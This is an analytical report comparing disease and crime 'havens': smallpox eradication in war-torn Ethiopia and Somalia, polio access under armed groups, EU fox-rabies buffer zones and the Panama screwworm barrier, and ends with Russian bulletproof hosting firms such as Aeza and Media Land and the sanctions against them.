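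The more important differences between vaccination and water repair seem to be practical. Vaccinators finish within days, everyone can see how many children they have reached, and neither side loses ground. Water pipes take far longer to repair and supply fighters as well as children, and Israel, which pipes in a substantial part of Gaza's drinking water, can use the supply as leverage. The comparison comes from a single war, but Sudan fits it fairly well, since Bashir agreed to a truce only after he was promised that it would not strengthen his enemy.

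Armed groups find it harder to agree to house-to-house vaccination on these terms. Vaccinators go to every door, and an armed group at war may reasonably suspect that these strangers are spies, especially after the CIA's operation in Abbottabad. Vaccinators at a mosque can learn much less. The Taliban accepted fixed sites in the south in 2018 while banning home visits, and the authorities returned to this arrangement in 2024.

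Armed groups agree most readily to campaigns that keep vaccinators out of people's homes, but these campaigns also reach the fewest children. Fixed posts in Afghanistan achieved 68% to 85% coverage in 2023 and 2024. Campaigns with that coverage could raise immunity substantially and still leave enough unprotected children for polio to survive, particularly if they miss the same ones each time.

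## How smallpox was eradicated during the Cold War

The last natural cases of smallpox occurred in the Horn of Africa in 1976 and 1977. Ethiopia was fighting several insurgencies and was about to go to war with Somalia. Rebels kidnapped vaccinators, and Somali officials hid cases, so the smallpox campaign met many of the obstacles that still hinder polio eradication. It still finished less than eleven years after its main phase began in January 1967.

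Smallpox spread mainly through face-to-face contact. The severe form killed nearly a third of its victims, and a milder form, variola minor, killed about 2% or fewer. According to the Center for Global Development's *Eradicating Smallpox*, between 1.5 and 2 million people died of the disease in 1966.

### How the two rivals shared the work

The Soviet Union left WHO in 1949 in protest at American influence there and returned in 1956. In 1958 its deputy health minister, Viktor Zhdanov, proposed eradicating smallpox worldwide through compulsory vaccination and offered 25 million doses of vaccine. *Smallpox Eradication*, a case study by the Washington think tank CSIS, gives several motives. The Soviet Union had eliminated smallpox by 1936, but hundreds of cases a year were still arriving from India and Pakistan, and it wanted a bold health programme of its own to counter American influence at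 WHO. The Soviet Union gave 1.4 billion doses between 1958 and 1979, most of the vaccine the campaign used.

Little happened at first. WHO spent only about $500,000 a year on smallpox in the early 1960s because it was already committed to eradicating malaria, a project the United States favoured. American officials saw the smallpox plan as a Soviet initiative that might compete with the malaria project.

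American officials changed their minds in 1965, when President Lyndon Johnson was looking for a project to mark International Cooperation Year. Health work abroad was also a fairly cheap way to improve the country's image during the Vietnam War. From 1967 American staff helped clear smallpox from 20 countries in west and central Africa, and the United States eventually spent about $32 million on the global campaign.

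WHO let the American and Soviet governments contribute without working for each other. Its smallpox staff came from 73 countries, and its teams could work in places that might have refused an American mission. WHO was not a completely neutral employer, because Donald Henderson, the American epidemiologist who ran the programme, kept his US government salary. Soviet leaders objected to him at first but later told him that they had checked him out and trusted him. When some of the Soviet vaccine was found to be ineffective, Henderson settled this quietly with his Soviet counterparts. He also went to Moscow to help review candidates after the Soviet government asked for more of its own people in the programme.

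*The Intensified Smallpox Eradication Programme, 1967-1980*, a chapter of WHO's official history, reports that the programme never had more than 150 professional staff in any year, and that they sometimes guided as many as 150,000 workers. WHO could not compel any country to take part, and until the 1970s it could barely communicate with some of them, including white-ruled Rhodesia and South Africa.

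### Short of money to the end

In 1966 WHO's member states approved $2.4 million for the campaign's first year, or roughly $50,000 for each country that needed a programme. Barrett reports that the budget passed by two votes. During the first seven years, all donors combined gave less than $200,000 a year in cash. Donated vaccine was worth far more, but the programme also needed cash for petrol and vehicle repairs.

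Donations did not increase much as the program succeeded. In July 1975, with smallpox almost gone from Asia, the staff calculated that they would need $1.56 million for 1976 on top of WHO's regular budget, but they had $345,000. The following February, when Ethiopia was the only country known to have smallpox, Henderson wrote that the money for Ethiopia would run out in April or May. The United States gave $3 million that May.

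WHO's own structure made the shortage worse. *The Intensified Programme, 1967-1980*, a later part of the same chapter of WHO's history, reports that regional directors controlled their own budgets and rarely gave money up. At the end of 1970 Henderson tried to move funds from the Americas, where the disease was about to disappear, to Asia and Africa, but the director-general left the allocations as they were. WHO later cut its smallpox allocation by 29% while asking governments for special donations, and Henderson learned of the cut from the published budget.

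Henderson helped to write the official history after years of asking for more money, so he had reason to stress how little he got. But budget figures and memos from the time support him. Global Policy, summarising Barrett's later work, adds that the shortage was partly political, because no strong lobby in the rich countries was pressing for eradication.

### What eradication was worth

In 2003, Barrett estimated the ratio of benefits to costs for smallpox eradication at about 90 to 1, and in 2007 at over 400 to 1. The estimates probably differ because they use different discount rates for future savings and count different parties' spending.

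According to the Center for Global Development, smallpox was costing the world about $1.35 billion a year in the late 1960s, and eradication cost $298 million in all. At a discount rate of 5%, permanently ending that yearly cost is worth $27 billion, or 91 times the total spending. At 3% it is worth $45 billion, or about 460 times the $98 million that came from international sources. Barrett may have calculated the higher figure differently, but the choice of discount rate and of which spending to count is enough to explain the gap.

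The $200 million that the affected countries spent themselves could arguably be left out, since they were already spending about $10 million a year on smallpox vaccination and would presumably have continued. The benefits are less certain than the costs. About $1 billion of the yearly total is the estimated loss to developing countries, mostly lost output, scaled up from a calculation for India. The ratio of benefits to costs is still about 23 to 1 at a 5% discount rate if we count only the $350 million a year that smallpox precautions cost rich countries.

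### Ethiopia during revolution and insurgency

Ethiopia's government refused for nearly three years even to discuss a smallpox programme. *Ethiopia, Yemen and Democratic Yemen* traces the refusal to the country's American adviser on malaria eradication and his Ethiopian counterpart, who had persuaded the health minister that a smallpox campaign would ruin the malaria campaign. American aid was therefore funding a smallpox campaign that one of its own advisers was helping to block.

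In October 1969, while the minister was abroad, a subordinate accepted WHO's latest request for a visit. Henderson and a colleague flew in at once and drafted a plan. Kurt Weithaler, an Austrian who directed the hospital of the Emperor's guard, showed the plan to the Emperor without telling them, and the Emperor ordered the minister to support it.

Work began in January 1971 with 39 field staff in a country of about 25 million people, most of whom lived more than 30 kilometres from an all-weather road. They recorded 26,329 cases in the first year. All were variola minor, which made the campaign harder in some ways because patients often felt well enough to travel, and neither the government nor the villagers thought the disease especially urgent. Many highlanders also preferred variolation, the old practice of deliberately infecting people with material from a smallpox sore. It usually gave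 protection but could start outbreaks.

By 1973 the yearly count was down to 5,414. Famine followed, and in 1974 a revolution deposed the Emperor. Fighting intensified in Eritrea, the central highlands and the Ogaden, a desert region where ethnic Somali guerrillas were fighting Ethiopian rule. Land Portal describes the smallpox campaign as the only UN programme that kept operating in the country throughout the revolution.

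Armed groups killed two Ethiopian vaccinators and kidnapped other staff. The programme had leased helicopters to reach the highlands, and a hand grenade destroyed one shortly after it had brought a team to a village. A bullet hit another helicopter's fuel line and forced it to land. In 1977, during the search that followed the last Ethiopian case, rebels captured a Canadian pilot, William Waugh, and demanded 40,000 Ethiopian dollars. They released him four days later without getting the money.

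The campaign reached contested areas of Ethiopia in several ways. Tadesse Fissehaye, an Eritrean, ran it in Eritrea. He explained its purpose to the rebels and could usually travel throughout the province. Smallpox stopped spreading there in December 1972, before the war became much worse. Elsewhere the programme hired local people whom the rebels knew. In 1974 Sudan, Kenya and the French territory that is now Djibouti sent their own teams across the border into Ethiopia to search and vaccinate.

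The guerrillas in the Ogaden seized nine vehicles, but they usually protected the smallpox teams. They warned one team to leave a town by helicopter just before attacking the town. In other towns they killed the people inside government buildings but left the smallpox camps alone.

The Blue Nile gorge, in the highlands, was closer to a true haven. Its inhabitants were hostile to strangers, and for much of 1974 and 1975 the teams could only work around its rim. When rumours of smallpox came from one village, a schoolboy with relatives there went to play with the local children and brought back scabs, which a laboratory confirmed as smallpox. In 1976 the programme sent teams with armed guards into infected parts of the region, and the last case in Gojam, the province north of the gorge, occurred at the end of March.

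Ethiopia's last known patient, a three-year-old girl in the small nomad village of Dimo in the Ogaden, fell ill on 9 August 1976.

### The cases Somalia concealed

Nomads crossed the unmarked borders of the Ogaden with their herds, and a whole camp could move 50 kilometres after a report of rain. The CDC described Ethiopia, Kenya, Somalia and Djibouti as a single epidemiological unit.

WHO had assumed that smallpox could not last among so few people. The disease had died out in Somalia around 1962 without a national vaccination campaign. But drought and war had since crowded people together at waterholes and food camps, and vaccinators had reached only 10% to 20% of the nomads in the south. Smallpox could also spread very slowly through a small group. In a band of 44 nomads it caused 19 cases over five months, one or two at a time.

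Somalia reported 38 imported cases between 1972 and early 1976, and only four infections resulting from them. *Somalia and Djibouti* recalls that WHO headquarters doubted this because Somalia had few staff and no organised surveillance. But headquarters was busy with Ethiopia and did not send anyone to check.

Smallpox became established in Somalia again at some point in 1976. Local officials hoped to stop it quietly, because they did not want their country to be the last infected, especially after years of criticising Ethiopia's programme. WHO's own smallpox adviser in Somalia knew about the cases and kept quiet too.

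Henderson inadvertently ended the concealment by letting it be known that WHO was planning to announce the world's last case. Somali officials could see how embarrassing a later discovery would be, and by then there were also cases in the capital, Mogadishu. In September 1976 the officials sent specimens from two patients for testing, and a laboratory in Atlanta found the virus.

The disclosure was only partial. Officials said the patients had caught the disease in Ethiopia, where a large team then searched in vain for six months. The hospital in Mogadishu kept some smallpox patients in a section whose cases it did not report. It officially registered 34 cases that year, but an unofficial register that became known in 1978 listed more than 500. Outsiders believed the official account. Remarks from late 1976 in the Lasker Foundation's *World Health Organization* call the containment of the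 Mogadishu outbreak "rapid and thorough".

The Somali government would not let WHO staff search the rest of the country. The health minister said a search would need at least $2 million, though WHO had offered $350,000. WHO did not pay what amounted to a ransom. In January 1977 its leaders met privately with a Somali member of its executive board, who agreed to a search on the original terms. The government also asked the searchers not to record earlier outbreaks, which spared it some embarrassment, much as accepting Indonesian vaccine later did for the governor of Kano.

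Searchers began work in March and soon found smallpox across the south. Villagers still hid patients. In one village Abdul Gadir El Sid, a Sudanese sanitarian, saw fresh pockmarks on several faces, though everyone denied having had any cases. He deliberately drove his vehicle into deep mud, and four people in the crowd that came to push it out had active smallpox.

In May the government declared a disaster and appealed for help. Canada, Sweden and Britain flew in vehicles and supplies, and by mid-June more than 3,000 Somali workers were in the field. The programme paid about $32 to anyone who reported an unknown outbreak, and in many areas these rewards brought in two-thirds of the reports. Nomads disliked the distant isolation camps, so workers built thorn enclosures near the nomads' own camps and paid patients to stay inside. Immunity among the nomads rose to about 90% by September. Somalia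 recorded 3,229 cases that year, only 13 of them fatal.

### Merca and the search for remaining cases

On 12 October 1977, a vehicle carrying two smallpox patients stopped at the hospital in Merca, a port of 30,000 people, to ask for directions. Ali Maow Maalin, a 23-year-old hospital cook, rode along for a hundred metres to show the way. He had once worked as a temporary vaccinator but had never been successfully vaccinated.

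Maalin developed a fever ten days later and a rash on 26 October. The hospital diagnosed malaria and then chickenpox, and he received many visitors. When he began to suspect smallpox, he kept it to himself because he feared the isolation camp. A nurse reported him on 30 October. Health workers identified 91 people who had met him face to face, 12 of whom had no vaccination scar. They vaccinated 54,777 people in two weeks. None of his contacts caught the disease, and nobody has caught it naturally since.

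Smallpox had twice reappeared after seven weeks or more without a reported case, so WHO required two years of searching before it would certify that the disease was gone. The search had to include the Ogaden, where there was a war. The Somali army occupied most of the region in July 1977 and kept health workers out. From late August, WHO advisers and Somali staff set up five posts along the border and hired former Ethiopian programme workers to search on foot. They looked into 410 rumours and tested 151 specimens without finding smallpox. From November, some of the WHO advisers crossed the border, against diplomatic restrictions.

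The work was dangerous. In June 1977 guerrillas seized Claudio do Amaral, a Brazilian epidemiologist, on his way to check a rumoured case that turned out to be chickenpox. He found that one of their leaders already knew the names and postings of all the epidemiologists. The guerrillas handed him and his team to the Somali authorities eight days later.

Ethiopia and Somalia both sent delegates to a planning meeting in Nairobi that September, while Somalia was occupying Ethiopian territory. But the report on the Ogaden search was so politically sensitive that few people were allowed to see it even in October 1979, and some outsiders doubted that anyone could be sure the region was free of smallpox. Eradication was certified at the end of that year.

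### Features of the disease that made havens weaker

Smallpox was easy to find because every infectious patient had a rash that anyone could recognise from a picture card. In 1972 two men searched a remote Ethiopian district of 275,000 people where no one had reported a case for six months. Officials and health workers knew of no cases, but five people at markets and schools told the searchers about the same small outbreak, and later surveys confirmed that it was the only one. Polio, by contrast, can spread silently, as it did in Borno.

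Vaccination left a scar and smallpox left pockmarks, so surveyors could check official claims about past vaccinations and outbreaks by looking at people. In Yemen in 1978 they found 2,514 people with pockmarks, none younger than 11, which was good evidence that the virus had disappeared around 1969. In Somalia a proper survey of scars would have exposed the exaggerated vaccination figures years earlier, but nobody carried one out.

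The smallpox vaccine kept well in the heat, and one dose protected people for years. Teams therefore needed to reach each person only once, whereas polio vaccinators have to negotiate access for several rounds.

Containment reduced the need for access still further. If each case would infect three others when nobody was immune, critical coverage would be two-thirds. Instead of immunising that share of the population, a campaign could find and isolate each patient and vaccinate people nearby, preventing two-thirds of the infections the patient would otherwise cause. About 10 to 14 days passed between one round of cases and the next, so teams had time to reach each outbreak. By the end of 1973, Ethiopia's programme had given vaccinations equal to only a third of the population and had cut reported cases by about 80%. Containment was not the only cause of this decline, because earlier smallpox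 and variolation had also made many people immune.

Containment works badly if people near a patient refuse the vaccine, so some teams used force. In India and Bangladesh between 1973 and 1975, vaccinators sometimes broke into homes at night and vaccinated people who resisted. The historian Paul Greenough, who documented this in the 1990s, argued that such methods can leave resentment that harms later vaccination campaigns. It is hard to say how much harm they did.

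Smallpox died out in some havens without mass vaccination. When searchers could at last travel widely in the Blue Nile gorge, in 1977, they found that it had stopped spreading there although few people had been vaccinated. Yemen's last known cases came just before its mass vaccination campaign started, after a large epidemic had left many people immune. The virus had no animal host, so once it ran out of people to infect in a place, it could return only if somebody brought it back.

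### Features of politics that helped

Both superpowers gained from eradication and had no reason to protect the disease, and nobody made a living from smallpox. The Somali minister tried to charge for access and the rebels tried to sell a pilot, but neither would have lost income if the virus had disappeared. Somali officials benefited from hiding cases only while the cases stayed secret. Once the cases were discovered, the officials could best limit the embarrassment by completing eradication.

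Guerrillas had little to fear from smallpox teams, many of whom were local people. No intelligence agency is known to have used the campaign as cover, as the CIA later used a hepatitis vaccination drive in Pakistan.

The politics of polio resemble those of smallpox in some respects. No government makes money from polio, and rival powers have supported its eradication. But polio has persisted more than 25 years past its original target date. That suggests the features of the smallpox virus and its vaccine did more than politics to end smallpox, though comparing two diseases can't settle the matter.

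### A triumph of cooperation or a lucky match

Barrett ranks smallpox eradication among the greatest achievements of international cooperation. CSIS presents it as a model for rival countries, including the United States and China today. Good evidence supports this view. Soviet vaccine and American money and staff were essential, and neighbouring African countries worked inside one another's territory during a war. Ethiopia's programme only received adequate resources in late 1975, and it then stopped transmission in less than a year.

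On a more sceptical reading, the campaign succeeded because it had an easy target and a few very determined people. The official history denies that it was generously financed or run like a military operation. Ethiopia's programme depended on a subordinate's reply and a doctor's friendship with the Emperor. Timing also helped, since Eritrea was clear before its war intensified, and Ethiopia's last known case in the Ogaden occurred eleven months before the Somali army invaded in July 1977. If the virus had still been spreading there at the time of the invasion, nobody could have contained it for some time.

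The two readings can be reconciled. Governments did cooperate, but so little that the campaign would probably have failed against a disease that was harder to find or needed repeated vaccination. Eradicating smallpox required unusually little cooperation, particularly from the people who controlled the last infected places. They had to let a team in long enough to find the patients and vaccinate those around them, and often they did not have to do even that.

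## Buffer zones along the border of an infected neighbour: fox rabies in Europe

When nobody can clear a haven of infection, its neighbours can still try to stop it spreading by keeping a buffer zone, a belt of protected territory along the haven's edge. The European Union (EU) has used one for years against fox rabies.

Rabies kills practically every person or animal that develops symptoms. In the 1940s the virus spread to red foxes in eastern Europe, probably from domestic animals. It then advanced 15 to 60 km a year, reaching France in 1968 and Italy in 1980 (Robardet, Bosnjak and colleagues, 2019, *Zero Endemic Cases of Wildlife Rabies*).

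### How to vaccinate a fox

Governments first tried killing foxes. This did little to control rabies and may have made it worse by breaking up the animals' social groups and bringing more of them into contact with unfamiliar foxes. In the 1970s researchers showed that foxes could be immunised by mouth, and Switzerland ran the first field trial in 1978.

*Current Status of Rabies and Its Eradication in Eastern and Southeastern Europe* describes the usual bait as a plastic sachet of weakened live virus inside a coating that foxes like to eat. The bait also contains tetracycline, an antibiotic that marks the teeth, so laboratories can tell whether a fox shot by hunters had eaten one. Aircraft drop 20 to 25 baits per square kilometre every spring and autumn.

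EU programmes aim to immunise 70% of foxes with vaccine baits, which in the simplest model is the critical coverage for an R0 of about 3.3. But wild foxes live only one to three years, so the immune share of the population falls quickly without further vaccination. If a programme reaches 70% and then stops, and unvaccinated young replace half the foxes over the next year, immunity falls to 35% and R rises from 1 to about 2.2.

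Vaccination programmes seem to fall short of the 70% immunity threshold. In 2018, 72% of foxes tested across the EU had eaten a bait, but only 49% had antibodies. *Integrated Surveillance of Trichinella spp. and Rabies Virus-Neutralising Antibodies* reports that 57.9% of foxes tested in western Romania had antibodies below the protective level, and that wild boar often eat the baits. If the threshold were 70%, R would be about 1.7 with 49% of foxes immune, and rabies should have been spreading, yet the EU had only eight cases in 2018. Either the tests miss some immune foxes, which is possible because countries use different tests, or the true threshold is lower than 70%.

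### The fall in cases and the return of the virus

*The elimination of fox rabies from Europe* (Freuling, Hampson and colleagues, 2013) compared 22 vaccination programmes between 1978 and 2010. Nine countries eliminated fox rabies in that time. Reported animal cases across Europe fell from 17,202 to 7,581 a year, and about four-fifths of the remaining cases were outside the EU.

Countries needed a median of 17 campaigns to cut cases by 90%, and 28 campaigns, or about 14 years, to reach zero. Cases fell roughly exponentially as spending accumulated, so going from ten cases to five cost about as much as going from 10,000 to 5,000, which made it tempting to stop early.

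Patchy vaccination programmes took far longer to eliminate rabies. Freuling and colleagues' model predicts a median of 25 campaigns when each one covers the whole infected area, and 62 when successive campaigns cover little of it and barely overlap. Latvia and Lithuania at first vaccinated only part of their infected territory, then ran short of money and stopped, and their later programmes got no benefit from the earlier ones. In Germany, foci that survived in Hesse reinfected two neighbouring states that had been clearing the disease.

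In 2008 rabies reached northern Italy from the Balkans, despite a vaccinated zone in Slovenia. In 2012 it entered Greece, which had been free of rabies, from what is now North Macedonia. Greece had no vaccinated zone along the border, although there had been cases just across it.

The effect of an infected neighbour is less clear in the statistics than in the examples. Freuling and colleagues did not find that the length of a country's border with infected areas affected how many campaigns it needed. They suspect their measure was too crude, because it ignored how rabies in the neighbouring country changed over time.

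### Why the EU vaccinates other countries' foxes

A member state next to an infected country can't safely stop vaccinating its foxes. Freuling and colleagues describe such countries as permanently in the "endgame", the stage when preventing each case costs the most. If the neighbour vaccinates too, fewer infected foxes reach the border.

The EU therefore pays 100% of the eligible cost of buying and distributing vaccine in neighbouring countries, compared with 50% to 75% inside its own territory. It has promoted programmes in Russia, Belarus, Ukraine, Moldova, Turkey and six countries or territories of the western Balkans. This funding resembles the payments in Barrett's model, except that the neighbours mostly lack money rather than willingness. Some of the help goes through member states. Albasat's *NSA receives support from EU to eliminate rabies in animals* reports that Romania's veterinary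 authority passed on 11.39 million lei to Moldova.

The width of the belt varies. Poland agreed with Ukraine in 2012 to vaccinate a strip about 100 km wide in Ukraine. Romania made similar agreements for strips 100 km wide in Ukraine and 50 km wide in Moldova, while Hungary maintained a strip at least 50 km wide on its own side. *Two Sylvatic Rabies Re-Emergences in Central-Eastern Europe over the 2021–2022 Period* (Robardet, Smreczak and colleagues, 2023) puts the combined width at 150 km or more and considers that width proven.

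A small country with long borders doesn't save much by vaccinating only near them. *Analysis of seroprevalence in target wildlife during the oral rabies vaccination programme* describes how Lithuania vaccinated the whole country until 2015, and from 2016 only the zones bordering Kaliningrad, Belarus and Poland. Those zones still covered 35,300 km², more than half the country, and received 1,715,000 baits a year.

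### What a permanent belt costs

Freuling and colleagues estimate the direct cost of a campaign at €0.82 per bait plus €2.01 for each square kilometre covered. Take a belt 1,000 km long and 50 km deep, with 25 baits per square kilometre twice a year. It covers 50,000 km² and uses 2.5 million baits, so the yearly cost is

2 × 50,000 × (0.82 × 25 + 2.01) ≈ €2.25 million

At a discount rate of 3%, paying that for ever is equivalent to paying €75 million today. A belt 150 km deep would cost three times as much, or €225 million.

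These figures are probably too low, because the prices are more than ten years old and leave out surveillance. The EU allocated €131.4 million to rabies eradication between 2014 and 2019, or about €21.9 million a year. Divided by the 19.5 million baits laid in 2018, that is €1.12 per bait. If the EU covered between half and three-quarters of the full cost, each bait cost €1.50 to €2.25, and the 50 km belt would cost €3.7 million to €5.6 million a year. The present value of maintaining the belt for ever would be roughly €125 million to €190 million.

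The alternative is to eliminate rabies in the neighbouring country. At Freuling and colleagues' prices, vaccinating all of Ukraine, about 600,000 km², would cost €27 million a year. Over fourteen years, that has a present value of about €305 million, compared with €225 million for the deep belt. Elimination would bring Ukrainians considerable benefit, as two people there died of rabies in 2024. But Ukraine would then need its own belt against foxes from Russia and Belarus. One strain now entering the EU circulates as far east as Kazakhstan and Tuva, in Siberia, so there is no obvious place to stop vaccinating.

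### Setbacks since 2021

The EU had only five rabies cases in 2019 and was aiming for none by 2020. HaDEA, an EU agency, later gave the end of 2022 as the target, but cases rose. The counts below exclude bats. Those for 2021 and 2022 come from Robardet and colleagues, and those for later years come from *The European Union One Health 2023 Zoonoses report* and *The European Union One Health 2024 Zoonoses Report*.

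| Country | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poland | 113 | 36 | 7 | 43 |
| Romania | 5 | 28 | 49 | 25 |
| Hungary | 0 | 4 | 15 | 18 |
| Slovakia | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 118 | 71 | 71 | 87 |

The Polish outbreak of 2021 was concentrated in Mazowieckie, the region around Warsaw, which had not had fox rabies for 17 years. The strain had previously been found mainly in western and southern Poland and in countries to the west and south. The outbreak therefore does not look like a failure of the eastern belt. Further vaccination stopped it by the end of 2022.

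Romania's trouble came largely from gaps in its own vaccination. It ran no campaign in spring or autumn 2021 or in spring 2022, and cases rose from 5 to 28. More than half of the 2022 cases were in cattle, which catch rabies from other animals, so Romania was probably missing many infected foxes. GF-TADs' *Report SGE RAB7* (2026), the record of an international meeting of rabies experts, notes that a Romanian official blamed procurement delays and budget overruns for further difficulties in 2025. That year a stray dog infected a person in Romania, the first locally acquired human case reported in the EU since 2012.

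In Hungary and Slovakia, the war in Ukraine is a more likely cause. Teams had vaccinated the Ukrainian side of the Hungarian border from 2017 to autumn 2021, but Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022 made it almost impossible to drop baits from aircraft along the border. That September, Hungary found its first rabid fox in five years, 5 km from Ukraine, and Slovakia found a rabid badger near the border. Both countries were still vaccinating their own side. Two of the Hungarian foxes were young and had no tetracycline in their teeth, so they had either missed the baits or come from somewhere without any. The timing fits the loss of vaccination on the Ukrainian side, but Romania's missed campaigns could also have contributed, since the same strain was spreading in all three countries.

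The inner half seems to have held reasonably well. Robardet, Smreczak and colleagues (2026), in *Rabies Reemergence, Central Europe, 2022–2024*, measured how far cases in the four countries were from Ukraine or Moldova between January 2023 and September 2025. Most were within 50 km and almost all within 100 km, and the distance did not grow. At its old speed, the virus could have advanced 40 to 165 km in that period. But the virus keeps arriving. A strain new to the current outbreaks appeared in Poland in February 2024 and in Romania that August.

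Member states have responded by intensifying vaccination in the buffer zone. *2025-2026 Rabies Control Plans* (Dubois, 2025) lists two additional campaigns in south-eastern Poland and twice the usual bait density in part of eastern Hungary.

Ukraine has also rebuilt much of its programme, vaccinating in 4 regions in 2023, 14 in 2024 and 21 in 2025. Workers lay the baits by hand, which is less effective than dropping them from aircraft. Ukrinform's *Most cases of rabies in Ukraine occur in foxes, dogs and cats* reports that the spring 2025 campaign left out regions including Donetsk and Luhansk, where much of the fighting was. But in October 2026 teams laid 334,309 baits in the Kharkiv region, which borders Russia, at the standard 25 per square kilometre, according to Объектив's *Более 334 тысяч приманок разложили на территории Харьковщины* (2026).

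Moldova has been less successful. Albasat reported a projection that rabies in Moldovan foxes would fall to zero by 2026, but PRO TV Chișinău's *ANSA a început campania de vaccinare antirabică a vulpilor* (2026) reports 96 rabies outbreaks among the country's animals by 20 October.

### The sterile-fly barrier in Panama

The United States has long paid for a similar belt against the New World screwworm, a fly whose maggots eat the flesh of living animals. Aircraft release huge numbers of sterilised males, and because females generally mate only once, most wild females lay eggs that never hatch. According to the Congressional Research Service's *New World Screwworm* (2026), the United States and its partners cleared North and most of Central America this way. They did not try to clear South America and instead settled on a permanent barrier in the Darién Gap, the jungle between Panama and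 Colombia, where the strip of land to cover is narrow. Newsroom Panama's *The United States Releases Millions of Flies over Panama Every Week* puts the cost at $15 million a year. The US Department of Agriculture estimated in 2025 that its spending on the barrier saved American cattle farmers $2.3 billion a year.

The fly broke through in early 2023, and nobody has established why. Suggested causes include a doubling of cattle numbers in Darién and a laboratory strain that wild females had come to avoid. There was also little spare capacity to produce flies, because a Mexican factory had closed in 2012, the television station KION reported. Panama's plant took 19 months to go from 20 million flies a week to 100 million. Output is now about 150 million, while experts recommend 500 million (Reuters, *How the US was left exposed to the flesh-eating screwworm*, 2026). Mexico has had about 51,000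 cases. The fly reached Texas in June 2026, and the United States had 128 cases by 12 November (Kite, *USDA reports sharp spike in New World screwworm infestations*, 2026). The United States barred Mexican cattle for more than 15 months and has been reopening the border port by port since August (USDA, 2026). It is also building a fly factory in Texas under a $610 million contract, about 40 times the old barrier's annual running costs.

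### When a belt works

A vaccination belt works best when the infection spreads slowly. Fox rabies advances 15 to 60 km a year, so it would take two and a half to ten years to cross a 150 km belt even if nobody there were vaccinating. Romania could therefore miss three campaigns without exposing Germany. Polio moves with travellers, so a belt around Kano would not have kept it out of Indonesia. A network quarantine would have even less time to respond, since a file can cross a border in seconds.

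A buffer zone also depends on the disease spreading locally. Infected foxes mostly travel on foot, but people can carry other infected animals much farther. In 2022 someone took a stray dog from a Slovak village on the Ukrainian border to a shelter in Trenčín, at the other end of the country, where it died of rabies. None of the dogs it met there caught the disease. Transport of infected animals may become a larger problem, because Ukraine's rabies cases in the first half of 2025 included 224 cats and 216 dogs but only 89 foxes.

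Finally, the people running the belt have to notice an incursion and have reserves to send. Rabid animals behave strangely and die, so hunters and vets find most cases, and the experts at the GF-TADs meeting recommended testing foxes killed on roads as a cheap way to find more. In Panama, inspectors confirmed 621 screwworm cases in the barrier zone in 2022, the most since 2006, and the plant raised its output in response from 20 million flies a week to 24 million.

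## Hosting companies that ignore police requests

A company can also be a haven. Criminals need servers that stay connected to work online, and the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *"Bulletproof" hosting providers* (2025) notes that very few online criminals have the skills to run such servers securely themselves. Many rent from bulletproof hosts, companies that promise to ignore complaints and police requests.

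### How a server stays online

A server needs a building, an address and a route for its traffic. The building is usually a data centre, which supplies power, cooling and a physical network connection. The address is a number that tells other computers where to send data. Hosting companies get blocks of addresses from an internet registry or lease them from another company.

A hosting company depends on other networks to connect its servers to users. The internet consists of tens of thousands of separately run networks, each with its own identifying number. Each network announces to its neighbours which blocks of addresses it serves, and they pass this on until networks everywhere know where to send data. Under a peering agreement, two networks exchange traffic directly, often without payment. Under a transit agreement, a smaller network pays a larger carrier to connect it to everybody else.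 People who write about bulletproof hosting tend to call both arrangements peering. If every neighbour refused to carry a host's traffic, its servers would keep running but nobody outside could reach them.

Most websites also have a domain name, which browsers use to look up the numerical address. If police seize the name, visitors can't find the site until the operator registers a new name, but the server and its connection still work.

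A host often depends on different companies for its building, IP addresses, network routes and domain name, sometimes in different countries. Police can therefore put pressure on several companies, and a bulletproof host tries to make sure that losing any one of them does little damage.

### How hosts protect themselves

The simplest way to protect the machines is to keep them in a country whose police won't act on foreign requests. But many bulletproof hosts don't own all the machines they rent out. CISA's *Bulletproof Defense* (2025), a guide by nine cybersecurity and law enforcement agencies from six countries, reports that these hosts increasingly resell servers and addresses leased or stolen from legitimate companies, which may not know who the real users are. The security firm Intel 471 says that hosts that don't depend on particular physical servers can quickly reroute traffic after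 a seizure.

Shell companies make it harder to establish who is responsible for a server. In March 2026 a Russian-speaking host called Virtualine advertised an "additional protection plan" for customers who were subject to an official police request. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *"Bulletproof" website domain seized in international law enforcement operation* (2026), Virtualine would move the customer to a shell company with no visible connection to itself and switch the server back on. Other hosts stall, for example by demanding onerous paperwork before considering a request.

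A host can also change the network its addresses belong to. Many defenders block traffic by network number, but according to CISA a host can get a new number from a registry in two to five business days and move its addresses there. Suppose defenders take T days to notice each move and the host takes D days to get its next number. Anyone using the block is then protected for a share of the time equal to

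D / (T + D)

If defenders take five days to notice a host's new number and the host takes five days to replace a blocked one, the block works half the time. If defenders take 45 days to notice, it works a tenth of the time. A host that applies for its next number before losing the current one is barely interrupted.

### Aeza and its new names

Aeza Group, a hosting company in St Petersburg, rented servers to the operators of Lumma and Meduza, programs that steal passwords and other personal data. According to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Global Bulletproof Hosting Service Enabling Cybercriminals and Technology Theft*, its customers also included a ransomware group, which locks or steals victims' files to extort money, and BlackSprut, a Russian online drug market.

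On 1 July 2025 the United States froze Aeza's American assets and barred Americans from dealing with it. The sanctions also covered four of its leaders, two Russian subsidiaries and a British branch that leased IP addresses to Meduza's operators. Foreigners who do business with a sanctioned company risk penalties too, so the sanctions can deter banks and suppliers outside the United States.

Russian police had already arrested two of Aeza's three main owners over BlackSprut, a drug market that Aeza hosted and that sold to Russians. The third owner was running the company in their absence. Russia was evidently able to act against Aeza, so its failure to deal with harm to foreigners looks more like unwillingness than inability, although one case can't establish that.

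After the sanctions, the security firm Silent Push detected Aeza's addresses moving to a different network. American officials then found that Aeza had rebranded, appointed a new director and built infrastructure with no obvious link to the old company, according to The Record's *US, allies sanction Russian bulletproof hosting services for ransomware support*. It was using Hypercore, a British-registered company, as a front, along with companies in Serbia and Uzbekistan. The United States sanctioned all three on 19 November, twenty weeks after the first round.

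One of Aeza's replacements was a British company, even though British investigators had worked with the Americans on the July sanctions. A host apparently doesn't need a friendly government for every part of its business, since it can set up a front company wherever the registry makes few checks.

### Why Media Land stayed online

Also on 19 November 2025, the United States, Britain and Australia sanctioned Media Land, another St Petersburg host. Its owner, Alexander Volosovik, uses the name Yalishanda and has been in the business since at least 2010, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK, US and Australia Sanction Russian Bulletproof Hoster Media Land*. The three governments said Media Land had served some of the best-known ransomware groups, including LockBit, BlackSuit and Play.

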